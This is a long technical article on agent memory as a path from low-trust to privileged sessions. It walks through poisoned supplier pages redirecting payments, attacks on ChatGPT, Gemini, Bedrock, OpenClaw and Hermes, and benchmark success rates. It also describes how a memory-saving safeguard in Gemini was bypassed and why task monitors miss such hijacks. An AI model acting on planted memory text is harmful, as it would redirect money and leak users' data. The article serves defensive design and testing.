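# Agent memory as a path from low-trust sessions to privileged ones

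## How a note from one session gains the permissions of another

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can open a web page, edit a file or send a payment as well as answer a question. The model itself retains nothing from one job to the next. If an agent seems to remember a customer's name from last month, software called the harness saved the name then and added it to the model's input today. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software that runs the model and manages its memory. Anthropic describes its own harness as a loop that calls the model and routes the resulting tool calls to whatever carries them out.

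A session is one bounded run of an agent, with its own tools, permissions and context (the text given to the model at each step). The context is lost when the session ends, but whatever the agent saved in a memory store remains. A memory store is any place the agent can write in one session and read in a later one, such as a notes file, a scratch directory, a database or a saved summary. According to Microsoft (2026), assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT store a user's preferences, details of past projects, and explicit instructions such as "always respond formally". Because instructions have a legitimate place in memory, a developer can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in its notes.

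*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the context into four parts: the developer's standing instructions, the session history, the current request, and whatever stored material the harness loads. All four reach the model as one run of text. The harness may put a heading such as "saved notes" above the stored material, but the heading is only more text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model has no internal distinction between "data" and "instruction" because it only predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give some passages priority or by marking others as data, but neither method creates a boundary that always holds.

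### A bank account in a note

Suppose a company uses one agent for all its purchasing. In a browsing session, the agent compares suppliers' websites. Those pages are untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or operator can control, so the operator makes this a low-trust session, without permission to make payments. An attacker has altered one supplier's page to say that the supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. The agent saves the new details in a note, as a diligent buyer would. Weeks later, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. This opens a payments session, which is privileged because it has a permission the browsing session lacked. The harness loads the notes on this supplier, and the agent pays the invoice into the attacker's account.

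Hu and colleagues describe nearly the same theft, which starts with a forged invoice containing a request to send all future payments to a given account. The agent saves a summary of the invoice to memory and uses that summary to make a payment weeks later.

Neither session exceeded its permissions. The browsing session read a page and saved a note, and the payments session paid an invoice that was really due, at an employee's request. The supplier's page could contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, but the note didn't need to include a command. False bank details were enough to redirect the payment. A filter that looks for suspicious commands is unlikely to flag a change of bank details, because suppliers do change banks.

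A memory store is dangerous when a session exposed to untrusted content can write to it and a second session, with permissions the first lacks, can read it. One such permission is enough, even if the second session has fewer permissions overall. A builder can identify this risk without knowing the attacker's wording. For example, suppose one session can send email, another can deploy code, and both read untrusted content and share a notes file. An attacker who influences either session can then use the notes to exploit the other's permission.

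Exposure can also be indirect. Suppose a weekly session compiles the browsing notes into a purchasing handbook, and the payments session loads only the handbook. The attacker's account number still passes through the weekly session, even though that session never opens a web page. The escalation path is the whole chain of writes and loads from web page to payment.

Shared stores are an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets developers share one store among several agents with different access rights. It gives the sensible example of a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable stores for individual users. The safety of a deployment depends on the rights its developer picks.

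Cisco researchers found a path of this general kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a developer cloned a repository, the agent noticed missing dependencies and offered to install them, and the developer approved. The malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory, its global configuration and its system prompt, which held the instructions it trusted most. From there it could affect sessions in unrelated projects, even after a reboot. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt. That removed the most authoritative route, but moving a memory to a less authoritative part of the context doesn't change who wrote it. The attacker in this case also got a package installed on the developer's machine, which is more access than an attack through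 the supplier's page requires.

### Why limiting each session's tools is not enough

One precaution is to give each session only the tools its job requires. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a specific limit. Until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three in the same session should work under supervision, such as human approval.

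The purchasing agent appears to pass because each of its sessions has only two of the three properties. The browsing session reads untrusted pages and changes state by saving notes, but it doesn't touch anything sensitive. The payments session can access the company's money and send it out, but it never opens a web page. However, the sessions share a memory store. When the payments session loads a note saved by the browsing session, it gains the third property, because the note is an untrustworthy input.

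Meta equates a new session with a fresh context window, but a window that the harness fills from a shared store is not fresh as the rule requires. A careful reader could still apply the rule correctly by counting memory as an input. Meta's example of an internal coding agent suggests this reading, because the developers filter everything in the agent's context by author. The same filter on stored notes would catch the note about the supplier's new account, if the note still recorded its author.

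David C quotes a simpler rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. If the rule applied across sessions, the payments session would lose its permission to make payments as soon as it loaded the note. But the harness would need a record that the note came from a web page, and an ordinary notes file doesn't contain one.

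### The four stages

Xie and colleagues call the pattern cross-session stored prompt injection. They assume a fairly weak attacker who can put text where the agent will meet it in normal use but can't edit the memory store, rewrite the context or force a later session to load anything. The attacker doesn't need to know what the later user will ask or still be active during that user's session.

The attack begins with injection, when the agent opens the supplier's page. Persistence, the write step, follows if some influence of the page remains in stored state after the session ends. A one-line summary that includes the account number is enough, so the text doesn't have to survive word for word.

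Incorporation happens when stored material is loaded into the context of a later session. Some stores load in full at the start of every session. Others load a note only when a search or file read retrieves it, so the note may have no effect for months. Activation happens when the loaded material changes an answer, a decision or a tool call in the attacker's favour. In the purchasing case, it changes the payee of a transfer.

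The attack works only if all four stages succeed, so a defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. The model may decline to save the note, the search may miss it, or the payments session may keep using the account already on file. These failures happen often enough to matter, but all four stages still succeeded in 41.9% of attempts on average in the researchers' own benchmark.

The division also lets an operator control what may influence a particular session, even after losing control of what stays in the store. A poisoned note can't redirect a payment if no session that can make payments ever loads it, either directly or through a summary.

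Xie and colleagues point out that the attacker's goal need not visibly conflict with the user's. The employee asked for a payment and the agent reports making one, so a monitor that looks for abandoned or hijacked tasks would find a completed task.

### Stored cross-site scripting

Xie and colleagues name this pattern after stored cross-site scripting, a similar attack that web developers have dealt with for decades. In that attack, according to MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, an application saves dangerous data in a trusted store, such as a database, forum or log, and later reads it back into a page. In MITRE's example from an administration console, an attacker registers a new user with a script in the name field, and the application writes the name to a log. When an administrator opens the log, the browser runs the script and sends the administrator's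 login cookie to the attacker, who can then log in as an administrator if the console is reachable from outside.

The user name corresponds to the supplier's page, the log to the notes file and the administrator to the payments session. But the fix for cross-site scripting doesn't carry over to agent memory. According to MITRE, the most effective fix is for the application to encode stored text properly as it builds the page, so that the browser displays a script as characters instead of running it. This works because browsers follow a fixed grammar that distinguishes script from text. It usually works even where a developer forgot to check an input field.

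A prompt has no grammar that separates commands from data. No known encoding lets a model read an account number and also guarantees that the model won't use it. David C compares this with database injection, which developers can fix by separating commands from data completely, and thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

A stored script generally has to remain valid code to run, but a planted note can be summarized several times and still name the attacker's account. Searching the memory store for the attacker's original wording may therefore find nothing.

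### The confused deputy

The bank accepts the payment because the payments session is allowed to make it. Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive their debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

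The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and could not specify which one it was using. In the purchasing case, the company grants the right to pay and a web page determines the payee, but the bank receives both as one valid instruction. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user who could name the billing file but held no token for it could not have used the compiler to access it.

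Hardy also considered having the compiler check file names, but every version of the check failed because some users had good reason to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files kept growing. Telling the payments session to watch for suspicious notes has much the same problem, because a note about a genuine change of bank looks just like a false one.

According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler the extra licence. A note-taking feature can go wrong the same way. It may be harmless for a year in an agent that only browses, then become an escalation path when someone lets a later session make payments, even though nobody has changed the memory code.

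David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they should expect a language model to remain confusable and use external safeguards to limit what the model can do.

### Biba's rules and the three defences

Kenneth Biba worked out general rules for this problem in a report for the US Air Force, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba wanted to stop unreliable information from corrupting important information, and gave every active program and every passive file an integrity level. For an agent, sessions take the place of programs and memory stores take the place of files. Write *i*(*x*) for the level of *x*. The strict version of the policy has two main rules:

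- No reading down: a session *s* may read a store *m* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*m*).
- No writing up: a session *s* may write to a store *m* only if *i*(*m*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

Another rule bars a program from invoking one at a higher level, so the browsing session here could not launch a payments session itself. Biba proved that under the two main rules, information can never move to a higher level. When a session reads one store and writes to another, the session's level is at most the first store's, and the second store's level is at most the session's. The second store therefore can't be at a higher level than the first, and the same holds across a chain of any length.

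If the browsing session has a low level *L* and the payments session has a high level *H*, no level *i*(*m*) for their shared store allows the first to write to it and the second to read it. The browsing session can write to the store only if *i*(*m*) ≤ *L*, and the payments session can read it only if *H* ≤ *i*(*m*). Together these require *H* ≤ *L*, which is false. The operator has to remove the write, remove the read, or let levels change as information moves. The three main defences correspond to these options.

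Denying low-trust sessions write access to the notes file enforces the rule "no writing up". The file keeps its high integrity level because the browsing session can't change it. Used alone, this rule is what Biba called the ring policy, which lets every program read anything. It prevents direct tampering, but each program must check what it reads. A payments session that opens the browsing session's scratch files is still exposed to whatever that session wrote there.

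Separate stores apply the rule of "no reading down". The browsing session can write anything to its own store, but the payments session never loads from that store. Biba acknowledged the drawback that many files become unreadable to a given program. Similarly, the payments session won't receive notice of a genuine change of bank unless an authorized person transfers it.

Lowering a label to match the least trusted input follows the low-water mark policy, a variant in which levels can change. After a session reads a store, its level drops to the lower of the two, and from then on it may write only at or below that level. The payments session could load the supplier note, but its level would drop to the note's and it could no longer move the company's money. Biba found that this policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, because one careless read could lock a program out of files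 it needed until it was restarted.

Another version also lowers the level of the file being written. Biba thought it poorly suited to computer systems because it reveals corruption without preventing it, and careless programs would eventually reduce every file to the lowest level.

That objection is weaker when each memory carries its own label, because one bad note then doesn't lower the authority of the whole store. Hu and colleagues give a summary the lowest authority among its inputs, a rule they trace to Biba's low-water mark. They count the model as an input with the lowest authority, so anything it writes keeps that authority until its owner raises it. A label that only reveals corruption must still be enforced. In their design, which they have not yet built, the payments session keeps its powers, but a check outside the model refuses any payee that traces back to a web page unless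 the owner approves.

Biba's guarantee holds only if people outside the system assign the levels correctly. If an operator forgets that the browsing session writes to a log that the payments session sometimes reads, the operator won't have assigned that log a level.

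## Finding every way text enters memory and every session that loads it

An operator can't assign a level to a store that nobody has listed. Before choosing a defence, a builder needs an inventory of where the agent saves text and which sessions load it. This takes four steps:

1. List every memory store, including files and databases that nobody calls memory.
2. For each store, list the sessions that can write to it and the sessions that can load from it.
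3. Mark every session that reads untrusted content directly.
4. Follow the writes and loads outward from the marked sessions, and note the permissions of each session they reach.

The fourth step is mechanical once the lists are complete, but completing them is harder because an agent may save text in ways its builder never thought of as memory.

### A path through two stores

The purchasing handbook described earlier is a small example. Browsing reads suppliers' websites and saves what it finds in a store called Notes. Drafting reads Notes and writes step-by-step instructions from them to another store, Procedures. Payments reads Procedures and pays invoices.

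A builder who checks these sessions in pairs will probably miss the path from Browsing to Payments. Those two sessions share no store. Browsing and Drafting share Notes, but Drafting can only edit documents. Drafting and Payments share Procedures, but Drafting never opens a web page. To see the path, the builder has to put all three sessions in one table and work out the last column.

| Session | Reads untrusted content directly | Loads from | Writes to | Permission that matters | How web text reaches it |
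|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Yes | None | Notes | Open web pages | Directly |
| Drafting | No | Notes | Procedures | Edit documents | Browsing → Notes |
| Payments | No | Procedures | None | Send money | Browsing → Notes → Drafting → Procedures |

To fill in that column, the builder marks Browsing as exposed and then applies two rules. An exposed session exposes every store it can write to, and an exposed store exposes every session that loads from it. The marks spread from Browsing to Notes, then to Drafting, Procedures and Payments. In symbols, let *W*(*s*) be the stores that session *s* can write to, *R*(*s*) the stores it loads from, and *E* the set of everything exposed:

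- If *s* is in *E*, then every store in *W*(*s*) is in *E*.
- If any store in *R*(*s*) is in *E*, then *s* is in *E*.

The builder starts with the sessions marked in step 3 and repeats the rules until they add no new marks. This must end because every round but the last adds at least one mark, and the deployment has a finite number of sessions and stores. A short script can do this for a deployment too large to check by eye.

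A mark means that web text can reach a session, but it might not, because Drafting could leave the attacker's sentence out of the procedure it writes. The marks therefore overstate the danger, and if every session shares one store, they will probably cover the whole deployment. The permissions column shows which chain to cut first. Payments can send money, so the chain that ends there matters more than the one that ends at Drafting. Cutting any link in that chain removes the mark from Payments, as long as no other chain leads to it.

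A new connection can bring deleted text back into a store without exposing any new session. Suppose someone later lets Payments save its receipts to Notes. The stores now form a loop, so text that an operator deletes from Notes can return from Procedures in a receipt.

### Building the lists from the running system

An agent can have many places to store text. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the saved state of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as a folder of text files holding the user's profile, the agent's identity, its working instructions, its long-term memory and a set of dated notes. The agent may edit these files during any task. All of them can carry text from one session to the next, including those without "memory" in their names.

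The same assistant also runs on a timer, for example to check the inbox for urgent email, in sessions the user may never see. These background runs use the same files and tools as ordinary conversations. In one of the researchers' examples, a background run watches a share price and alerts the user, who replies with an order to buy. The agent then handles the order with the same saved state. An inventory limited to features a user can click on would miss these background runs, which read outside content unattended.

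A design diagram doesn't always show who can write to a memory store. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an example in a starter toolkit for Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. The toolkit gave each new agent a memory store and a role, or set of access rights, that covered every memory store in the customer's account. Unit 42 concluded that any agent could read or poison another agent's memory if it had the store's identifier. The same role let an agent download the other agent's software image, and the researchers found the identifier in a file in that image.

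Every agent in that system's account can read and write every store, so the inventory should list each agent as both a reader and a writer, even though a diagram would show only one agent per store. The roles also let any agent start any other, so the inventory should record which sessions can launch which.

Unit 42 reported this to Amazon in November 2025 and, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, published it on 8 April 2026. Amazon added a warning to its documentation and told Unit 42 that the default roles "should never be used in a production system". The attack starts from an agent the attacker already controls, which is a stronger position than owning a web page. Whichever position the attacker starts from, an inventory should copy its lists from the access rights in force.

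### Four channels into memory

Once the builder knows which sessions can write to a store, the next step is to find out what causes them to write. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels by what starts the write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command itself |
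| System-prompt-driven saving | Anything the model reads while working | The model, under a standing policy such as "save relevant information" |
| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | A summarising prompt and the model that follows it |
| Experience turned into procedure | A new workflow, a recovered error, a user's correction or a finished task | The model, if it judges the work worth repeating |

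Only the first channel needs a command. In the other three, an attacker can rely on the model to select the text for saving. In one of the researchers' examples, a network guide states that re-entering a password at a certain address is standard procedure. The address belongs to the attacker, and the agent saves the sentence as network policy.

Scanning incoming text for attacks is a poor substitute for finding every way text enters memory and every session that loads it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors on their memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 84% of attacks that contained recognisable patterns, such as commands or repeated claims, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

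The researchers trace the channels to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and system design. A builder can look for several of these. Agents typically save whatever the model chooses, without checking it first. Summarising prompts rarely require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can also make a page long enough to fill the context, so that the harness starts a summary while the malicious text is still there. Removing the "remember this" tool closes one channel, but the summariser may still write to memory.

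Researchers have documented attacks through all of these channels. In most of these attacks, the later session had the same permissions as the earlier one, and the attacker gained from new private data or from a wrong answer. Of the cases below, only eTAMP is an escalation in the strict sense, because the later session has a permission that the earlier one lacked.

### Saving on command

Johann Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on his security blog Embrace The Red, describes how he used memory in ChatGPT's macOS app to spy on later conversations. He demonstrated the attack to OpenAI in June 2024. A user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT then saved an instruction to its memory to send all future messages to the attacker, and the harness added this memory to every new chat. From then on, the app loaded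 an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's words in the image's address.

The later chats had no wider permissions than the first, but they contained more private data because the user kept typing. The app had no tool for sending messages to strangers, but displaying an image was enough to send data out, so an inventory should include image loading as an outbound channel.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report about planting false memories, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In September 2024, OpenAI stopped later sessions from leaking data through images, and Rehberger disclosed the attack on 20 September. But a website could still make ChatGPT save arbitrary memories.

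Google's Gemini generally doesn't call sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it processes untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger got past this restriction by delaying the save until the user replied. Hidden text in a document caused Gemini to include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user gave a common reply such as "yes". The summary ended with a question that invited that reply. When the user answered, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request.

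The saved facts included a false nickname and an age of 102. Rehberger then asked Gemini for the user's age to show that the planted memory worked. The demonstration did not involve wider permissions or sensitive data. Rehberger reported it to Google in December 2024, and OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) recorded it on 11 February 2025. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low but left open the possibility of a fix. Gemini showed the user a notice when it saved a memory.

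In the inventory, a session therefore counts as a possible writer to memory for as long as untrusted text stays in its context. Blocking the memory tool while the session reads a document isn't enough if the tool is available again at the user's next reply.

An attacker's command can arrive as the user's own message. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened an assistant with a prompt filled in from the link. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

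That is a count of attempts, so it doesn't show how many memories changed. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* explains that if an assistant does save such an entry, it can affect later, unrelated conversations, including ones about health or money. The company can benefit from a biased recommendation without wider permissions or private data. Microsoft's own researchers uncovered the practice. In an inventory, a user's message counts as untrusted content if a link can write it.

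### Saving under a standing policy

Many assistants have a general instruction to save whatever seems useful. The version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined had a vague policy like this, which left the model to decide what was relevant or important.

MemGhost, a program that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, writes emails that exploit such judgement. The attacker gives it a false memory to plant, and it writes a single email to the victim. The attacker can't see how the agent reacts or send a corrected version, so the researchers trained MemGhost on a local imitation of a personal assistant, rewarding it for emails that led the agent to save the false memory without mentioning it in the reply. The emails may also contain a direct instruction, so the attack can use the explicit channel as well as the standing policy.

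The researchers delivered their test emails through a real mail server, mixed in with harmless ones. The emails tried to plant false facts and preferences that could affect a user's health, money, security or daily work, or the accuracy of the agent's information. In a later session, without the email in its context, the agent received an ordinary request related to the false memory. In background runs of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the agent saved the memory, didn't reveal it and later acted on it in 87.5% of attacks.

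The attack carried text from a run the user might never see into a conversation the user trusted. It didn't gain any permissions, because both sessions had the same files and tools. Zhang and colleagues planned to notify the agents' developers and the model providers before publication.

Sender checks in the mail system are not a good reason to leave the inbox unmarked. Zhang and colleagues explain that the usual checks show only whether a message is authorised for its domain, and an attacker can own a domain or take over someone's account. Anyone who knows the address can therefore put text in front of the agent.

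### Summaries written after the user has left

Harnesses often summarize a session when it ends, and the model call that writes the summary is easy to leave out of an inventory. Unit 42 attacked this step in a travel assistant it had built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant could read websites and book, look up or cancel trips. Each user had a separate memory. The researchers kept Amazon's standard prompts but left Guardrails, its optional attack filter, off.

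Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published on 9 October 2025, traces an attacker's instructions from a web page into an assistant's session summary. The attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a page with hidden instructions. The assistant reads the page and replies normally, because the instructions are aimed at the model that later summarises the session. When the session ends, the harness sends that model the whole conversation, including the text of the page. Tags on the page imitate those marking the start and end of the conversation, so the model mistakes part of the page for its own instructions. It then copies the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented heading.

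Bedrock loads these summaries into the system instructions of every new session, and a developer can keep them for up to 365 days. In the demonstration, the user returned several days later to book a trip. The assistant made the booking and also sent the booking details to the attacker by opening a web page whose address contained them.

The assistant had the same tools in both sessions and could have opened the attacker's address during the first. By waiting, the attacker gained data from the new booking, which didn't exist yet in the first session. Amazon welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate with Guardrails and its prompt-attack policy. Unit 42 agreed that Amazon's built-in protections could stop this particular attack, and described the underlying weakness as prompt injection in general, not a flaw in Bedrock.

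The summariser should have its own row in an inventory table because it reads everything the session read, writes to memory, and has no user watching it.

### Records of earlier work

Some agents save methods as well as facts. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can turn a completed task into a skill, a set of steps it follows when a similar task comes up. Dash and colleagues give the example of a file that describes a successful software setup, in which one step fetches settings from the attacker's address. The agent takes this for a useful workflow, saves it as a skill, and automatically fetches the attacker's settings in later setups.

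Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them. If the attacker's step runs without an error, the agent treats it as tested and builds later versions around it. This revision process therefore belongs in both the readers' and the writers' columns.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, December 2025) planted false experiences in DataInterpreter, a data analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework. The agent saves past requests with the steps that worked, and imitates those steps when it gets a similar request. The attacker supplies a README file that looks like normal documentation and contains a block of code. When the agent runs the code, it creates a store of ordinary records mixed with false successes, labelled as validated and safe.

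When a later user asks for a routine analysis, the harness searches for similar records by shared words and by closeness of meaning, and gives the agent the results of both searches. A false record therefore needs to rank highly in only one of them to reach the agent. The agent may then copy unsafe practices from the record, such as skipping tests or running a script from the internet.

In the later session, the agent has the same tools but uses them less safely. That session may also belong to another user, because the store sits in a shared location, so the attack can reach that user's data. Srivastava and He tested a framework in the laboratory rather than a hosted product, so there is no vendor fix to evaluate.

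MemoryGraft depends on an agent that will run code from documentation, which is a strong assumption. Where it holds, restricting the memory tool won't help, because the code writes to the memory files directly. An inventory should list any session that can run code as a writer to every memory store it has permission to modify.

eTAMP, an attack on browser agents, uses a still simpler kind of record. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, studied agents that save a raw log of each task, including the pages they saw. Neither a command nor a model decides what goes into the log. This doesn't fit any of the four channels well, so a builder should add automatic logging as a fifth.

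In the researchers' example, a seller hides instructions on a product page for game controller covers. An agent shopping for a cover saves the page in its log. The instructions take effect only under a condition, such as the agent being on a particular site, so nothing unusual happens while it shops. Days later, the user asks the agent to research games on Reddit, and the harness retrieves the shopping log because it shows what the user likes. The agent then posts a favourable review of the seller's product.

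This case is the closest to the payments example. If an operator limits each task to the site it needs, the shopping session can't post on Reddit, but the later session can, so a check on site permissions would allow it to post the review.

The evidence is narrower than the example suggests. In a study published in April 2026, Zou and colleagues tested about 280 pairs of tasks with similar content on research copies of a shop, a forum and a classified ads site. For the main comparison, they constructed logs that already contained the attack. The highest success rate was 32.5%, for GPT-5-mini with deliberately unreliable clicking, scrolling and typing. The results show that models will sometimes act on a poisoned log across sites, but the study didn't test any vendor's product or measure how often a commercial browser agent would save such a log and find it again.

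### Loading at every start and loading by search

A builder should also record whether each session loads the whole memory store at the start or searches it for relevant entries. Hermes puts a fixed copy of its memory into the system prompt, and Bedrock does something similar with its summaries, so a poisoned entry in either reaches every later session, whatever the user asks.

One product can use both methods. Dash and colleagues describe OpenClaw as loading memory only when the agent calls a search tool, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe agents of this type as loading certain core files every time and searching for the rest. The two accounts may concern different files or settings, so an inventory should record the loading method for each file, and the builder should confirm it by checking the context a new session actually receives.

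Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and used it to compare OpenClaw and Hermes. Each case hides one attack in material that the agent handles during a task, such as an email, a file or a web page. After the task, a separate model checks whether the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the agent's memory. If it is, the agent is given a related question in a new session, and the same separate model checks whether the agent's answer or action reflects the instruction. Both agents ran the model GPT-OSS-120B with their default memory settings.

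The table gives the share of attacks that the agent saved and, among those, the share that influenced the later session.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: had influence once saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: had influence once saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command triggered by the user's reply | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
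| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | System-prompt-driven saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of past success | System-prompt-driven saving | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Poisoned procedure | Experience turned into procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |

About 5% of all attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes got through both steps, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results. Plausible false facts, the kind of text that redirected the supplier's payment, almost never worked on OpenClaw but got through about 27% of the time on Hermes.

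Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in saving to Hermes's looser policy and its low 2,200-character limit, after which it compacts its memory. They attribute the difference in influence to loading memory at every start. Both explanations are plausible, but the agents also differ in other ways, and the comparison didn't vary the loading method within a single agent.

The rates may not carry over to other deployments either. The study used one model, and for email, Slack and web tasks it supplied the malicious text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The table shows that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the harness, but the exact percentages are a less reliable guide for builders.

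Attackers have reason to prefer stores that load in every session. When Zhang and colleagues trained MemGhost, they gave full credit for a false memory in an always-loaded file and a fifth as much for one that a later search would have to find. But requiring a search did little to stop the finished attack. When the researchers replaced OpenClaw's files with Mem0, a database that retrieves memories by meaning, 85.7% of attacks in background runs still succeeded.

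An attacker can often guess what a future user will ask about and word the planted text to match. For example, a payments session will search for the supplier's name, which the attacker knows. In the inventory, a session that can search a store therefore counts as a reader of everything in it, unless a filter outside the model limits what the search can return.

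## Testing whether a planted note survives and acts

An inventory shows which paths an attacker's text could take, but not how often the text reaches the end of one. A builder can measure that with a test that runs across two sessions.

### Two sessions with only the stores in common

Xie and colleagues built a test of this kind called XSPI-Bench, after the initials of cross-session stored prompt injection. Applied to the purchasing agent, their procedure looks like this:

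1. Start a fresh copy of the agent with its memory stores in a known state.
2. Run a session that meets the planted content, such as a browsing task that opens the altered supplier page.
3. End the session and delete its conversation history, keeping only the stores.
4. Open a new session with a clean request, such as paying the supplier's latest invoice.
5. Record whether the agent saved the text, whether the new session loaded it, and whether it changed what the agent did.

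The third step is easy to get wrong. If any of the old conversation remains, the text can reach the second session without passing through memory, and the test no longer measures memory.

For the fifth step, Xie and colleagues compared the memory stores before and after the first session, traced what entered the second session's context, and checked the agent's tool calls against fixed rules. They used a language model as a judge only for cases the rules couldn't decide, and human checkers agreed with it in over 98% of sampled cases. When the attack is meant to cause a payment, the best evidence is a transfer to the attacker's account in a fake bank's records.

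XSPI-Bench has 486 cases set in e-commerce, travel and finance. Its agent resembles OpenClaw and has 14 tools in each setting. The researchers ran every case three times with each of five models: GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Three rates and their product

Suppose a tester makes *N* valid attempts. The agent saves the planted content in *N*<sub>W</sub> of them, a later session loads it in *N*<sub>I</sub> of those, and it achieves the attacker's goal in *N*<sub>A</sub> of those. This gives three rates:

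- The write rate is *N*<sub>W</sub> / *N*.
- The incorporation rate is *N*<sub>I</sub> / *N*<sub>W</sub>.
- The activation rate is *N*<sub>A</sub> / *N*<sub>I</sub>.

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves *N*<sub>A</sub> / *N*, the attack success rate from end to end.

In the e-commerce cases, GLM-5.1 had a write rate of 37.0%, an incorporation rate of 93.3% and an activation rate of 100%. The product of these rates is about 34.5%, and Xie and colleagues report 34.6%. Rounding and averaging over three repetitions could explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate was not much lower, at 28.4%, but it saved the content far more often, in 96.3% of attempts, and acted on only 39.6% of what it loaded.

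The totals look similar, but the two agents need different fixes. GLM-5.1 usually refused to save the note but obeyed every note it loaded, so it would be highly vulnerable if an attacker found another way to write to the memory store.

Multiplying average rates can misestimate the average success rate. Across all models and settings, the three average rates are 77.4%, 86.3% and 64.6%. Their product is about 43%, while the reported average success rate is 41.9%. Both figures are correct, because the product of averages generally differs from the average of products.

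Multiplying average write and activation rates across agents can misstate their overall success rate. Suppose one agent saves every note and acts on 40% of them, while another saves 40% and acts on all of them, and both load whatever they save. Each succeeds 40% of the time, but their write and activation rates both average 70%, which multiply to 49%. XSPI-Bench shows a milder form of this pattern, since some models that save notes readily are less likely to act on them. A tester can avoid the problem by adding up the raw counts before calculating any rates.

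### Getting the text saved

In XSPI-Bench, the first session receives the adversarial request directly. An agent may be more willing to save something when a request tells it to than when it finds the same words on a web page, so the 77.4% write rate isn't an estimate of how often a supplier's page would get its text into the notes.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) paired 700 documents, including news articles, court cases and code, with false memories about the user. Of these memories, 500 concerned a belief, preference or personal detail, and 200 concerned something the agent should do with its tools. The researchers developed one reusable block of attack text and inserted it into each document with the chosen memory.

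The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled the memory tool itself. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, that tested what the model did once a false memory was in its context.

| Model | Saved: beliefs and preferences | Saved: tool actions | Acted on a loaded tool-action memory during a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
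| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The write rate depends on the harness as well as the model. It fell for every model when a separate memory manager decided what to save. With GPT-5.5, the write rate for tool actions fell from 91.5% to 46.5%.

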